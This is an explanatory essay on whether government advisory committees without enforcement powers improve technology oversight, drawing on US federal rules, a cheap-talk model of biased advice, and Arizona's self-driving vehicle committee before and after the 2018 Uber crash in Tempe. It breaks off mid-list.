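# Do Advisory Committees Without Enforcement Powers Improve Oversight of Emerging Technology?

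## Advisory committees and the test they must meet

An advisory committee is a body that a government sets up to study a question, hear witnesses and write recommendations, which the government is legally free to reject. *Federal Advisory Committees*, a briefing from the Congressional Research Service, the research office of the US Congress, traces the practice to 1794, when George Washington appointed commissioners to investigate the Whiskey Rebellion, an armed revolt against a federal tax.

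Officials often set up advisory committees for new technologies because no existing rule quite fits the product, they do not yet know how dangerous it is, and a committee costs little and commits nobody to anything. Arizona's governor set one up for self-driving cars and filled it mainly with state officials. Cities, states, national governments and the United Nations have since set them up for artificial intelligence. These committees lack enforcement powers, meaning the legal authority to grant or refuse permits, compel information, order changes or impose penalties. Whether they still improve oversight is an open question. Oversight here means finding out what a technology does, setting limits on it and holding someone to account when it causes harm.

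### What does not count as an advisory committee

Several other public bodies resemble advisory committees. Regulators are the easiest to distinguish because they can enforce their decisions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, can keep a drug off the US market, and a company that sells it anyway breaks the law. Accident investigators are more similar to advisory committees. The National Transportation Safety Board can demand records and wreckage after a crash, but airlines and carmakers may decline its recommendations. Most advisory committees can neither demand evidence nor order changes.

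Some panels of officials look like advisory committees but make decisions. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, led by the Treasury, can impose conditions on a foreign purchase of an American company. Federal regulations treat such groups separately. Under *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (eCFR, 2025), a committee that mainly makes or carries out government decisions is "operational" and falls outside the law on advisory committees.

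University biosafety committees do more than advise, though they can be mistaken for advisory bodies because much of their work reads like advice to colleagues. A university that takes federal research money needs its committee's approval before certain genetic experiments can start, so the committee can stop those experiments by refusing approval.

A body is advisory if the recipient of its advice can ignore it without breaking the law or losing money. This test is more useful than the body's name, because the definition in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* (2024) covers boards, commissions, councils, panels and task forces alike.

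### Who sits on them

An officials' committee consists of government employees who sit on it because of their posts, such as the heads of the highway patrol and the motor vehicle department. Other committees draw all their members from outside government, usually scientists, engineers, doctors or people from the industry concerned. A mixed committee combines officials with outside experts or interest groups. A committee's parent agency is the department or office that convenes it, sets its questions and receives its advice.

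The case for outside advisers is that they bring practical knowledge that government officials lack. Hilary Babcock, an infectious disease researcher, served on a federal committee on infections in hospitals. In Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026), Babcock explains that officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention know the research literature well but don't work in hospitals, so they have little sense of what it takes to turn a finding into guidance that a ward can follow. Carrie Wolinetz, a former official at the National Institutes of Health, likewise says that committees raised practical problems that would not have occurred to someone inside government.

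The converse of Babcock's remark is that officials know how rules work once somebody has to administer them: which agency has authority over what, what an inspector can check at the roadside, and which earlier rules proved unenforceable. A panel of professors can recommend an excellent measure that no department has the staff or legal power to carry out.

Officials are also loyal to their own agencies. A transport director is unlikely to sign a report that finds the transport department missed something or that another department should take over. A less obvious handicap is that a committee of officials starts from what the government already knows. A hospital doctor on an outside panel brings new knowledge from the start, while officials have to seek it out by pooling what is scattered across departments or calling outside witnesses.

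### The federal rules and the gap in them

The main US law on advisory committees is the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972. According to the Congressional Research Service, some members of Congress thought that committees had multiplied, duplicated one another's work and too often met in private. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, quote a 1972 Senate report's warning that, without public scrutiny, committees could become a channel for influence "not in the public interest".

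The Act responded mostly with procedural rules. A committee may not meet until its parent agency has filed a charter stating the committee's objectives, the official it reports to, its expected cost and how often it will meet. Its membership must be "fairly balanced" in the views it represents. The public may attend its meetings, submit statements and inspect its minutes, drafts and working papers. The head of the agency can close a meeting if, for example, members will discuss classified information, but must give the reasons in writing. A committee expires after two years unless the President or the agency renews it or Congress has set a different term.

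The public also gets advance notice of meetings, though less than before. In 2016 the Congressional Research Service gave the usual notice as 15 days, and the rules as rewritten in December 2025 call for seven. The parent agency keeps close control of meetings through a federal officer, who must call or approve each one and attend it, and who may adjourn it in the public interest. The officer also approves the agenda, except on committees that advise the President.

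These requirements do not apply to a committee made up entirely of federal employees, because the U.S. Code excludes such committees from its definition of an advisory committee. These committees need no charter, balanced membership, public notice or minutes, but adding a single outside member makes all of those requirements apply.

The exemption makes some sense because officials from different departments meet constantly, and the government could hardly announce each meeting a week ahead. Agencies already complain that FACA's procedures are cumbersome for the committees it does cover, and some scholars think open meetings discourage candid advice. But the exemption leaves the committees whose members have the most reason to protect their agencies with the fewest disclosure duties, and an agency that wants privacy can get it by leaving outsiders off a committee. Under the eCFR rules, an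 agency can also avoid the Act's requirements by asking outside experts for individual opinions rather than a collective recommendation, and a subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee is generally exempt.

FACA also covers only committees that advise the federal government. Committees that advise state or local officials come under state open-meeting laws. Every state has such laws, but they differ in how far they cover bodies that only advise. Two committees with the same task and similar members can therefore leave very different public records if they are in different states.

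### How many there are

For years the number of federal advisory committees held steady at around 1,000. Stuessy and Marchsteiner counted 1,021 in fiscal year 2023, 58 percent of them required by statute. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committees had 72,200 members in fiscal 2015 and cost about $368 million, more than half of which paid for federal support staff. Most of those members and meetings had to do with awarding grants, so the totals are a poor guide to how much advice the government gets on overseeing technology.

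The second Trump administration ended about 160 committees in 2025, nearly a third of them against the recommendation of the agencies in charge, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice*. Since 1997, administrations had ended an average of 39 committees a year and created 47; in 2025 the administration had created six by the autumn. In the latest count, from 2026, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposes the cuts, found more than 750 committees at 51 agencies, including 484 at nine agencies with science-related missions. The General Services Administration (GSA), which keeps the federal register of committees, still put the number at "approximately 1,000" in its *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) management overview*, updated in April 2026, but that looks like an old round number that nobody has revised.

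Even the lower figure includes committees that exist only on paper. The Environmental Protection Agency's committee on children's health last met in August 2025, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, and Bloomberg Government found about a dozen boards at the Department of Homeland Security with no members at all. The figure also leaves out some work that continues outside FACA. Over two dozen of the boards that ended in 2025 had vetted requests for research money at the National Institutes of Health, and the institutes moved much of that work to ad hoc panels not covered by the Act, according to Bloomberg Government. Committees of federal officials also fall outside the Act, and the register does not show how many of them exist.

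### Four steps from advice to better oversight

The White House told reporters that the committees it dissolved were "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective". The Commerce Department gave nearly the opposite reason for ending 14 committees in February 2025. Its notice in *Federal Advisory Committees* records a finding that they had fulfilled their purposes. People who argue about whether committees work are often arguing about different things, so it helps to split "improves oversight" into four steps.

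1. The committee works: it has members, it meets and it produces advice.
2. It learns something the government did not know.
3. A decision or rule changes because of the advice.
4. Safety or accountability improves as a result.

An invented example shows how a committee can pass one step of the test and fail the next. Suppose a city lets companies run delivery robots on its sidewalks and asks five officials to advise on them. The officials meet every month and publish a report, so the committee works. It also gives the city new information, because a school for guide dogs tells the officials that the robots park across curb ramps, which no department had on record. The report recommends a speed limit of four miles an hour and a ban on stopping at ramps. The city council drops the ban and passes the speed limit, but the transport department had put the same limit in a draft before the committee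 first met, so the committee's advice changed nothing.

Evidence for step one is the easiest to find because agencies already keep the records. GSA's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) Data* covers costs, members, meetings and recommendations. The advocacy group Public Citizen counted 41 days of FDA committee meetings in 2024 and 15 in 2025, which clearly measures activity but none of the steps above it. Some committees fail even step one. The government appointed doctors, researchers and at least one patient to a committee on long COVID, then ended it within months. Michigan Public reported that the committee never met.

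Step two requires comparing what the agency knew when the committee began with what the committee told it. Hardly anyone collects this evidence. The usual substitute is testimony like that of Babcock and Wolinetz, which is plausible but comes from people who took part and thought the work worthwhile. A specific, dated fact would be much stronger evidence, such as a hazard, an incident or a piece of software in use that appears in the committee's papers but in none of the agency's earlier ones.

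The difficulty at step three is knowing what would have happened without the advice. Influence means a change in a decision or rule that would not have occurred otherwise. It is easy to confuse with the agreement rate, which is the share of decisions that match the committee's recommendations for any reason. In the robot example, the agreement rate is 50 percent but the influence is zero. Good evidence of influence includes a draft written before the advice that can be compared with the final rule, or a decision that went against what officials plainly wanted. Juan Meza, a mathematician, told Michigan Public about a committee that advised Department of Energy leaders against an investment in supercomputers. The leaders reluctantly followed the advice. Since they had wanted to spend the money, the committee probably changed their decision, though the account is one member's memory of events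 years ago.

A bill that Senator Gary Peters introduced in July 2025 would require agencies to report each committee's recommendations and whether anyone acted on them, according to the summary at Congress.wiki (2025). Researchers could then calculate how often agencies follow their committees' advice across the federal government. The reports would be less useful for measuring influence, because an agency can act on advice to do what it had already planned.

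Accountability, one of the two halves of step four, can occur without step three. Kelly Holley-Bockelmann, who served on NASA's astrophysics committee, told Michigan Public that the agency did not listen to some of its advice, and that members wanted it on record anyway. If a published warning later lets Congress or a journalist ask why the agency ignored it, the committee has made someone answerable without changing the original decision. To show this, a researcher would need to find the later question and its answer as well as the warning.

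Safety is harder to establish, so most studies stop at the third step. Recommendations and rules are dated documents that a patient reader can compare. Injuries and deaths have many causes, may come years later, and with a new technology are often too few to count. Suppose the council in the robot example had passed the ramp ban, and robots injured nine pedestrians in the year before it and six in the year after. If the injuries are independent, a yearly count that averages nine will typically vary by about three in either direction by chance (the square root of the average), so the drop to six is weak evidence that the ban made pedestrians safer.

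Larger numbers do not remove the problem. Babcock's committee had been working on *Candida auris*, a drug-resistant fungus that spreads between hospital patients, when the government ended it. Scott Roberts, a doctor at Yale who treats such patients, expects the committee's loss to make the fungus problem worse. He may well be right, but cases had already risen sharply while the committee existed, so a further rise would not show that ending it was the cause. A fair test would need similar hospitals that still had the committee's guidance, and none remain when a national committee ends. Comparing places with and without committees can also mislead, because governments tend to set up committees where they expect trouble, which can make the places that have them look worse.

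## Arguments for and against advice without power

Defenders of advisory committees usually rely on five claims:

1. The government lacks knowledge that it needs about the technology.
2. The committee has that knowledge or can gather it.
3. The committee reports what it knows truthfully.
4. Publication makes the advice costly to ignore.
5. Decisions therefore improve.

Each of them can fail while the others hold.

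### Who knows what

Governments already employ experts, and an agency could spend a committee's budget on hiring more. According to a volume from the National Academies Press, a congressional subcommittee known as the Fountain Committee deplored the FDA's reliance on outside panels. It told the agency to train its own staff better and keep committees for exceptional scientific questions. Feinstein and Hemel (2020), in *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies*, found that political appointees turn to policy committees more when they disagree with their own career staff, so a lack of expertise may not be the usual reason for setting one up.

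In *Seeking Experts or Agents of Control*, Doherty (2013) compared the two motives using technical committees that agency heads created or renewed between 2001 and 2011, and found strong support for the wish to fill gaps in expertise. Doherty explains that companies and elite universities offer specialists more money or prestige than an agency can, so the agency uses committees to get advice from people it cannot hire. This is compatible with Feinstein and Hemel's finding, because they studied policy committees rather than scientific ones. A government facing a new technology probably has the same trouble hiring specialists, but a committee of department heads is poorly suited to solving that problem.

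The people who know a new product best tend to work for the companies that make it. In *Deliberate Participation*, Moffitt (2014) cites an estimate that about 38 percent of federal committee members in 1985 came from private industry. She concludes that full representation of the affected groups "consistently fails to materialize in practice". A committee of officials doesn't depend on industry members, but it lacks their knowledge of the product.

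Committee members can still know more together than they did apart. Canen and Iaryczower (2024) analysed transcripts of FDA panels and found that deliberation made decisions significantly more accurate, although changing the membership or the rules of discussion did not reliably help. A committee can also be useful without knowing more than the agency's staff. Doherty points out that staff have a reason to work more carefully when they expect outsiders to review their work in public, and to have this effect, reviewers need only be able to spot poor work.

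### How much a biased adviser will disclose

An adviser who knows the answer may slant it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an informed adviser who sends a message to a decision-maker, who then takes whatever action seems best. Sending the message requires no effort or expense, and the message binds nobody, so the model suits advisory committees well.

Suppose a state must decide how freely driverless taxis may operate, on a scale from 0 (a ban) to 1 (no limits). The best setting depends on how safe the cars are. The committee knows the best setting, but the decision-maker considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The decision-maker's loss is the square of the gap between the chosen setting and the best one, so a gap of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.04. The committee has a bias of 0.1 toward the taxi companies, meaning it always wants a setting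 0.1 higher than the best one.

Without advice, the decision-maker chooses 0.5 and expects to lose 1/12, or about 0.083. The committee cannot remove this loss by reporting the exact figure, because if the decision-maker believed its figures, the committee would add 0.1 to each. The decision-maker would learn to subtract 0.1, the committee would add more, and exact figures would no longer be informative.

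Vaguer messages can still be credible. With a bias of 0.1, the committee can send at most two, "low" and "high", with the dividing line at 0.3:

- On hearing "low", the decision-maker knows that the best setting is between 0 and 0.3 and chooses the midpoint, 0.15. On hearing "high", the choice is 0.65.
- A committee that sees a best setting of exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both choices, so it has no preference between the messages. Below the line it prefers the result of "low", and above the line the result of "high". It therefore gains nothing by lying.
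- For any bias *b*, the dividing line *x* has to satisfy *x* + *b* = ½[*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2], which gives *x* = ½ − 2*b*. A bias of 0.1 puts it at 0.3.
- The expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031.

*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) gives the same split and the same loss for this case. A biased committee that nobody has to obey thus removes more than 60 percent of the decision-maker's expected loss by choosing between two vague messages. At a bias of 0.25, however, the dividing line reaches 0, so the committee says "high" whatever it has seen. Its advice conveys no information at that bias or any larger one. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in Crawford and Sobel's general proof, but the theorem stands.

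The model assumes that the committee knows the best setting exactly, which no real committee does. With an unbiased adviser who can tell only whether the best setting is above or below 0.5, the decision-maker's expected loss falls to about 0.021, compared with 0.031 for the fully informed committee with a small bias. This is a good argument for committees of officials, who may know less than industry experts but want much the same thing as the decision-maker. It fails if the officials mainly want to protect their departments, because then they are biased as well as less informed.

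A decision-maker can also learn more from biased advisers by changing how they are consulted. Blume and colleagues describe work by Krishna and Morgan showing that a round of two-way discussion before the final message can almost always make both sides better off. Lu (2017) extended the model to several advisers and found that they still convey only part of what they know. Lu also found that the best advisers to consult have small, opposite biases, which supports the legal requirement of balanced membership. But the benefit may depend on hearing the advisers separately, and many committees merge their members' views into one consensus report.

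### Advice against an adviser's known leaning

In the taxi example, "low" is the more useful message. It narrows the best setting to a range of 0.3 and leaves an expected loss of 0.0075, while "high" leaves a range of 0.7 and an expected loss of about 0.041. Because the committee favours the companies, the decision-maker learns most when it recommends tight limits.

The political scientist Calvert (1985) reached a related result with a different model, in which a rational decision-maker may prefer a biased adviser to a neutral one. Myers (1998) explains in *When biased advice is a good thing* that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser warns of harm in a way that a neutral adviser's recommendation cannot.

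An industry-friendly panel can be more useful to a minister than a neutral one, even if it misses most dangerous products. Suppose a minister thinks a product is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and will restrict it only if at least 90 percent sure that it is dangerous. A neutral panel is right 80 percent of the time, so its warning raises the minister's estimate only to 80 percent and never changes the decision. An industry-friendly panel recommends restricting only 40 percent of dangerous products, but it also recommends restricting only 1 percent of safe ones. Its warning raises the estimate to nearly 98 percent, so the minister restricts the product.

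Approval from a friendly panel is weak evidence of safety. Recommendations that go against the members' interests, such as a transport department's own committee asking for an outside inspector, are more useful for judging a committee.

### Whether publication helps

Publishing advice matters when the government doesn't want it, because officials who reject it may have to explain why to reporters, legislators or judges. A government that wants the advice will use it either way. Feinstein and Hemel cite a 2018 case in which a federal court in New York found that the Commerce Department had ignored an advisory committee's recommendation. They note that courts sometimes treat ignoring a committee as a sign that a decision was arbitrary. Other courts have given committees' views little weight.

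Officials who expect advice to embarrass them can choose not to ask for it. *Policy Advice, Secrecy, and Reputational Concerns* (2000) models a politician who wants voters to believe that he can tell good policies from bad ones. Open disputes with experts damage that reputation, so he decides in secret and ignores important sources of information. Long and Beierle (1999), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act and Public Participation in Environmental Policy*, describe a milder version in real agencies, where staff were reluctant to consult the public outside formal committees because they feared lawsuits under the Act. The Act can also deter advisers. According to Feinstein and Hemel, the American Bar Association's committee on judicial nominees said it would stop giving advice if it had to comply.

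Publicity seems to make advisers more honest. *The Roles of Reputation and Transparency on the Behavior of Biased Experts* (Bourjade and Jullien, 2011) models a biased expert who cares about being hired again, and finds that it is best to publish both the advice and the expert's name. Publication can therefore improve the advice, but it can also give politicians a reason not to ask for any. A law requiring them to ask would remove that option. Committees made up only of federal officials are exempt from FACA, so they may publish nothing.

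### Whether decisions improve

An advisory committee can be influential and still give bad advice. Feinstein and Hemel cite several accounts in which the Defense Policy Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon, played an important part in President George W. Bush's decision to invade Iraq in 2003. If those accounts are right, the board had more influence than most committees ever will, but that influence is not evidence that the decision was good.

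The most direct evidence of improvement comes from drug safety. Moffitt checked which new drugs the FDA approved between 1986 and 2009 later needed a boxed warning, the most serious kind on a drug label, or prompted a safety alert. *The Benefits of Public Advisory Committees at the FDA*, published in The Regulatory Review, reports that these problems were far less common among drugs reviewed by committees without conflicts of interest than among drugs whose reviewers had such conflicts.

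The comparison covered few committees and was between two kinds of them, so it shows more about who should sit on a committee than about whether to have one. An innocent explanation is also possible, since the FDA may accept conflicted members mostly in new fields where few experts have no ties to industry, and drugs in those fields may be riskier whoever reviews them. Moffitt calls committees "only a partial antidote" to the agency's problems, which seems about right. Lavertu and Weimer (2011), in *Federal Advisory Committees, Policy Expertise, and the Approval of Drugs*, noted that there was little systematic research on how committees' advice influences policy.

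### The case against

Critics think a committee can leave oversight worse than if nobody had set it up. They make three claims:

1. A committee costs little and looks like action, so it relieves the pressure for binding rules.
2. Its advice arrives late.
3. It lends approval to decisions that officials have already made.

Jay Bybee, a law professor who later became a federal judge, included "masking the government's unwillingness to act" among the political uses of committees. Feinstein and Hemel quote his argument that appointing a committee delays action until the public forgets the matter or something more urgent comes up. If so, the harm is the loss of a law that a legislature would otherwise have passed.

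Defenders reply that advice can help bring about legislation. Feinstein and Hemel credit a federal committee with a central part in persuading Congress to spend millions of dollars on illnesses among veterans of the 1990–1991 Gulf War. That was spending rather than regulation, but Congress has also created committees and binding rules together. The Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974 set up an advisory council for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the council did not prevent later legislation. Zarkin's *Unconventional Pollution Control Politics* describes how Congress reformed the Act even though it was deadlocked on environmental law for much of the 1990s. The deadlock also shows that binding rules can stall for reasons unrelated to committees.

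The claim that committees substitute for regulation is more plausible when a governor or president sets one up without the legislature while a bill is pending. Good evidence for the claim would be a bill that had enough votes to pass until its supporters agreed to wait for the committee's report. A committee followed by years without a law is weaker evidence, since there might have been no law even without the committee.

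Delay is harmful, but so is a bad rule that is hard to change. The taxi example gives a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose the taxis run without limits until the state makes a rule, the committee's advice is as good as in the example, and losses add up over ten years.

| What the state does | Total expected loss over ten years |
|---|---|
| Makes a rule at once without advice and never changes it | 0.83 |
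| Waits one year for advice, then makes a rule | 0.61 |
| Waits two years for advice, then makes a rule | 0.91 |
| Makes a provisional rule at once and revises it after two years on advice | 0.41 |

Waiting is worthwhile if the committee takes less than about 21 months. The numbers depend on the assumptions, but the option in the last row would do best under most reasonable ones. A government can have both a committee and a rule, and the critics' complaint is strongest against governments that leave a technology without limits while the committee meets. Defenders reply that early rules may be wrong, but that is an argument for making rules easy to revise. For example, the EPA already had a binding limit of 50 parts per billion for arsenic in drinking water when it decided in 2001 to cut the limit to 10. Feinstein and Hemel say the drinking-water council played a role in that decision.

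The complaint that agencies use committees to borrow approval is harder to answer. An agency head who chooses the members and writes the question will probably get the desired answer, which the public may mistake for independent advice. Bybee counted seeking approval among the ordinary uses of committees, because an endorsement from a broad panel shows that the affected groups support a policy. Defenders reply that an endorsement is convincing only if the committee could have refused it, so an agency that wants one has to risk rejection. That defence works when outsiders can tell an independent panel from a compliant one, but they mostly can't when a committee of officials meets in private. As with the delivery robots, a dated draft would help settle a particular case.

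### Why governments keep committees they need not obey

Political scientists have offered several explanations for why advisory committees exist, and each implies a different view of when they help oversight.

Steven Balla and John Wright see advisory committees as a way for Congress to monitor agencies. They build on a distinction that Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz drew in 1984 between "police patrols", in which legislators inspect agencies themselves, and "fire alarms", in which they rely on citizens and interest groups to complain. A seat on a committee helps an interest group notice trouble. According to Feinstein and Hemel, Balla and Wright argued in a 2000 chapter that the members must have differing interests and be able to see the agency's information. A committee of officials from one department would struggle to meet the condition of differing interests.

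In a 2001 article, Balla and Wright emphasized the idea that Congress allocates committee seats so that the groups behind a law keep a say in how the agency carries it out. Their main example was the drinking-water council. The US Code's *National Drinking Water Advisory Council* (2019) gives five of its fifteen seats to the general public, five to state and local agencies and five to private groups, two of which must have links to small rural water systems. Balla and Wright found that appointments from 1995 to 1997 broadly matched the interests active in the debate over the original law.

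Such categories give an agency head wide discretion over whom to appoint. Feinstein and Hemel point to a recent appointee, apparently in a seat for the general public, who was general counsel of an iron manufacturer that had faced several prosecutions for environmental offences. Their broader finding that members' politics follow the president's party also counts against Balla and Wright, who would expect membership to reflect the coalition that passed the law. Balla and Wright's account would also be weaker if members complained repeatedly and no legislator took an interest. Hall and Miler offer the account some support on this point. In a single case, they found that lobby groups got friendly legislators to intervene with an agency, and that private interests did so more successfully than public ones, but they studied lobbyists rather than committee members.

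Moffitt argues that committees protect an agency's reputation. If doctors misprescribe a drug or patients misuse it, the FDA will get the blame. A public meeting beforehand airs the risks and spreads the responsibility. Moffitt found that the FDA's use of committees was associated with its wish to avoid congressional hearings at which officials would have to defend apparent failures. This self-interest can serve the public, since an agency that fears blame has a reason to disclose what might go wrong.

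Moffitt also found that the FDA more often sent innovative drugs with uncertain effects to committees, but a need for expertise would explain that just as well. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing scientifically difficult drugs that attract no political attention with scientifically routine drugs that are controversial. If the FDA convened committees for the difficult drugs and not for the controversial ones, that would be evidence against Moffitt's account. The recent fall in meetings, from 38 in 2024 to 11 by early November 2025 according to Worst Pills, Best Pills, may provide another test. If the FDA draws no more blame for later safety problems than it did before, the committees were not protecting it much from blame.

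In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of scientific committees at the EPA and the FDA, Sheila Jasanoff describes them as places where scientists and regulators negotiate which science is good enough to act on. Regulators often need an answer before researchers have settled the question, and choices such as how to weigh a risk are not purely scientific. On this view, a committee helps produce an account of the evidence that the agency can use and defend, whereas in the Crawford and Sobel model it only passes on facts it already has. Jasanoff argues that courts should defer to an agency whose scientific advisers support its findings, and examine its decision more closely when the two disagree or when the review was improper.

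Drafts and minutes could count against this account if they showed that members arrived with fixed conclusions and that the agency's reading of the evidence never changed during the exchange, because that would mean no negotiation took place. The account would also be weaker if opponents attacked the science behind a rule as often, and as successfully, when a committee had endorsed that science as when no committee had reviewed it.

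## Technical capacity: state committees on self-driving vehicles

Unlike the committee in the driverless-taxi model, real committees have to find out how safe the cars are. To do that, they need technical capacity, meaning the expertise, staff, time and money to assess a technology themselves. State committees on self-driving vehicles are a good test of technical capacity because several states dealt with similar companies and cars at about the same time. In March 2018 a test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian, and federal investigators spent 20 months examining the company and the state's oversight of it.

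### What it takes to judge a test programme

A company testing a self-driving car on public roads usually keeps a person in the driver's seat to take over when the software fails. Everyone expects failures from a prototype, so the safety of the test depends largely on how well the company catches them. To judge that, a committee needs three things:

1. Someone who can read a company's safety plan and notice what is missing.
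2. Knowledge of how well people monitor automation and how companies can keep them alert.
3. Reports of crashes and near misses.

Uber's written policies show why a good reader also needs the second kind of knowledge. According to the *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* from the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of the Arizona crash, Uber's self-driving division banned drivers from using hand-held phones and treated any violation as grounds for dismissal. It trained operators to keep their hands and feet hovering over the controls. But the division had no formal safety plan or fatigue policy, and it rarely checked its own camera footage to see whether operators were obeying the rules. A committee member might have found the written policies reassuring unless they knew to ask about the footage.

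The question matters because people watching an automated system stop paying attention when it works reliably for a long time, which investigators call automation complacency. NTSB (2023) told federal truck regulators that more than half a century of research supports this, and that no minimum standard exists for systems that detect an inattentive driver. Even a committee of specialists would therefore have had to rely on judgment. Ensar Becic, a project manager at the NTSB, described the same difficulty in FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*, saying that investigators kept asking how to tell whether a company's precautions were adequate when "there are no standards and assessment protocols".

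States got little help from the federal government. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, listed 12 safety areas in 2017 and invited companies to describe how they handled them. Replies were voluntary, and the agency did not evaluate them. Many lack meaningful technical information, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. The federal transport department named an Advisory Committee on Automation in Transportation in January 2017, but the committee met only once before the incoming administration dropped it.

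### Arizona's oversight committee

In August 2015, Governor Doug Ducey issued an executive order directing Arizona's agencies to support the testing of self-driving vehicles. The order also set up a Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee in the governor's office. Despite its name, the committee was to advise agencies on how best to "advance the testing and operation" of the vehicles, and it had no duty under the order to monitor the tests. The committee had no enforcement powers, but it advised the director of the transport department, who had some and could make further rules under the order.

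The Arizona Department of Transportation's page *Arizona Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee* lists nine members. The chair came from the governor's office. The departments of transportation, public safety and insurance each had two members, as did the University of Arizona, a public university. The committee was therefore made up mostly of state officials, with no member from a city, a safety group or a company running tests.

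The committee first met in August 2016, almost a year after the order. The meeting lasted 42 minutes and consisted of a slide presentation and public comment, according to *Governor's Office* (2018), a report by the Phoenix television station ABC15. The committee met again that October, but nobody took minutes, so there is no record of who came or what they discussed. It did not formally meet in 2017, or in 2018 before the crash.

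IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that a representative of the committee told federal investigators it had concluded that many other states' laws "stifled innovation and did not substantially increase safety", and that nothing more was necessary as long as companies obeyed the order and existing statutes. The article also reports that neither the committee nor the departments of transportation and public safety had collected any information from companies to monitor the safety of their tests.

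The committee was entitled to prefer light regulation, but its claim about safety was a guess. The NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), states that there was still no comprehensive study of whether state rules made testing safer. The committee also could not tell whether its own approach was working, because it had no data from companies in Arizona.

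The governor's office told ABC15 that the committee had fulfilled its purpose. It had met once to review the governor's order and once to review new federal guidelines. The office said the governor took continual advice on safety from the departments of public safety and transportation and from his policy staff. The transportation department added that members had kept talking between meetings and that no rule set how often they should meet.

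That is a reasonable defence of a committee whose task was to promote testing. But in making it, the office effectively admitted that the state handled safety elsewhere, in conversations that left no public record. The office's claim that the 2015 order required an operator behind the wheel of every autonomous vehicle is also doubtful, because the NTSB found that the order allowed testing with or without anyone in the car. John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, told ABC15 that he had "no idea what they were supposed to be doing". He pointed out that California had passed a law requiring its motor vehicle department to write regulations.

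In September 2017, during the year the committee did not meet, NHTSA published 12 safety areas in a successor to the guidelines that the committee had met to review. That September and October, Uber also went from two operators in each test car to one. Arizona required no application or safety plan from Uber, so the company had no form on which to report the change.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car had approached at 45 miles an hour, and its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking during tests. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about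 a second before the collision. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or lessen the impact.

The Board gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, its failure to deal with automation complacency, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and the Arizona transport department's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing". Naming the department rather than the committee was fair because the department could have made rules.

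Crash reports would probably have helped least of the three things a committee needs. IEEE Spectrum reported that Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018, most of them minor rear-end collisions. In one of the others, a car drove into a post in a bicycle lane, and in another, the operator swerved to avoid a head-on collision and the car hit a parked vehicle. A committee could have confirmed from these reports that the software made mistakes, but it would have learned little about operators watching television. The switch to a single operator was a clearer warning, and a state that asked for a safety plan would probably have learned of it.

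One crash cannot show what a better committee would have prevented. A committee could have saved Herzberg only if it had learned about the switch to one operator and recommended a second, the department had required one, Uber had complied, and the second operator had seen her in time. If each of these five steps had a 70 percent chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the chance of all five would be about 17 percent. These figures are invented, but they show how even a fairly competent committee could easily have failed to prevent her death.

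The absence of a crash is equally poor evidence. Uber also tested in Pittsburgh before March 2018, while Pennsylvania had no guidance for such tests. DeArman notes in *The Wild, Wild West* that Herzberg was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving vehicle. Anyone judging the states by pedestrian deaths at the start of that month would have concluded that Pennsylvania was managing well without guidance.

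### How Arizona responded

Ducey suspended Uber's testing in Arizona eight days after the crash. The state evidently did not need a permit system to stop a company, but it did so only after someone had died.

In November 2019 the Board made two recommendations to Arizona. In H-19-49, it asked the state to require an application from every company that wanted to test, with a plan for managing the risk of crashes and inattentive operators. In H-19-50, it asked the state to set up "a task group of experts" to evaluate the applications before granting permits.

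The group in H-19-50 would need no enforcement powers of its own. Its advice would matter because a company could not start testing until the experts had read its plan and the state had decided. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state officials, had already advised states in May 2018 to form committees on automated vehicles. The NTSB called that an important element but noted that the guidance did not recommend requiring companies to submit a safety plan for the committee to review and approve. A committee with no plans to review would have been in much the same position as Arizona's. DeArman, then a law student, went further in the *Arizona Law Review*, proposing that the legislature create a task force with the power to regulate the industry.

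The Board asked in its covering letter for a response within 90 days. More than a year later, NTSB (2021) still listed both Arizona recommendations as awaiting one. The Board did close a similar recommendation to the motor vehicle administrators' association in December 2020 as acceptably carried out. But it had asked the association only to tell states about the crash and encourage them to act, which is much easier than changing a state's law.

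Arizona did pass a law in 2021, but most of it was not new. According to ADOT's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*, the law codified much of an executive order that Ducey had signed on March 1, 2018, 17 days before the crash. The current rules are in the Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles*. A company may run a car in self-driving mode with a licensed driver who can take over, and the section requires no application or safety plan. To run a car with nobody at the wheel, the company must file two documents:

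- a plan for how police and the vehicle will interact;
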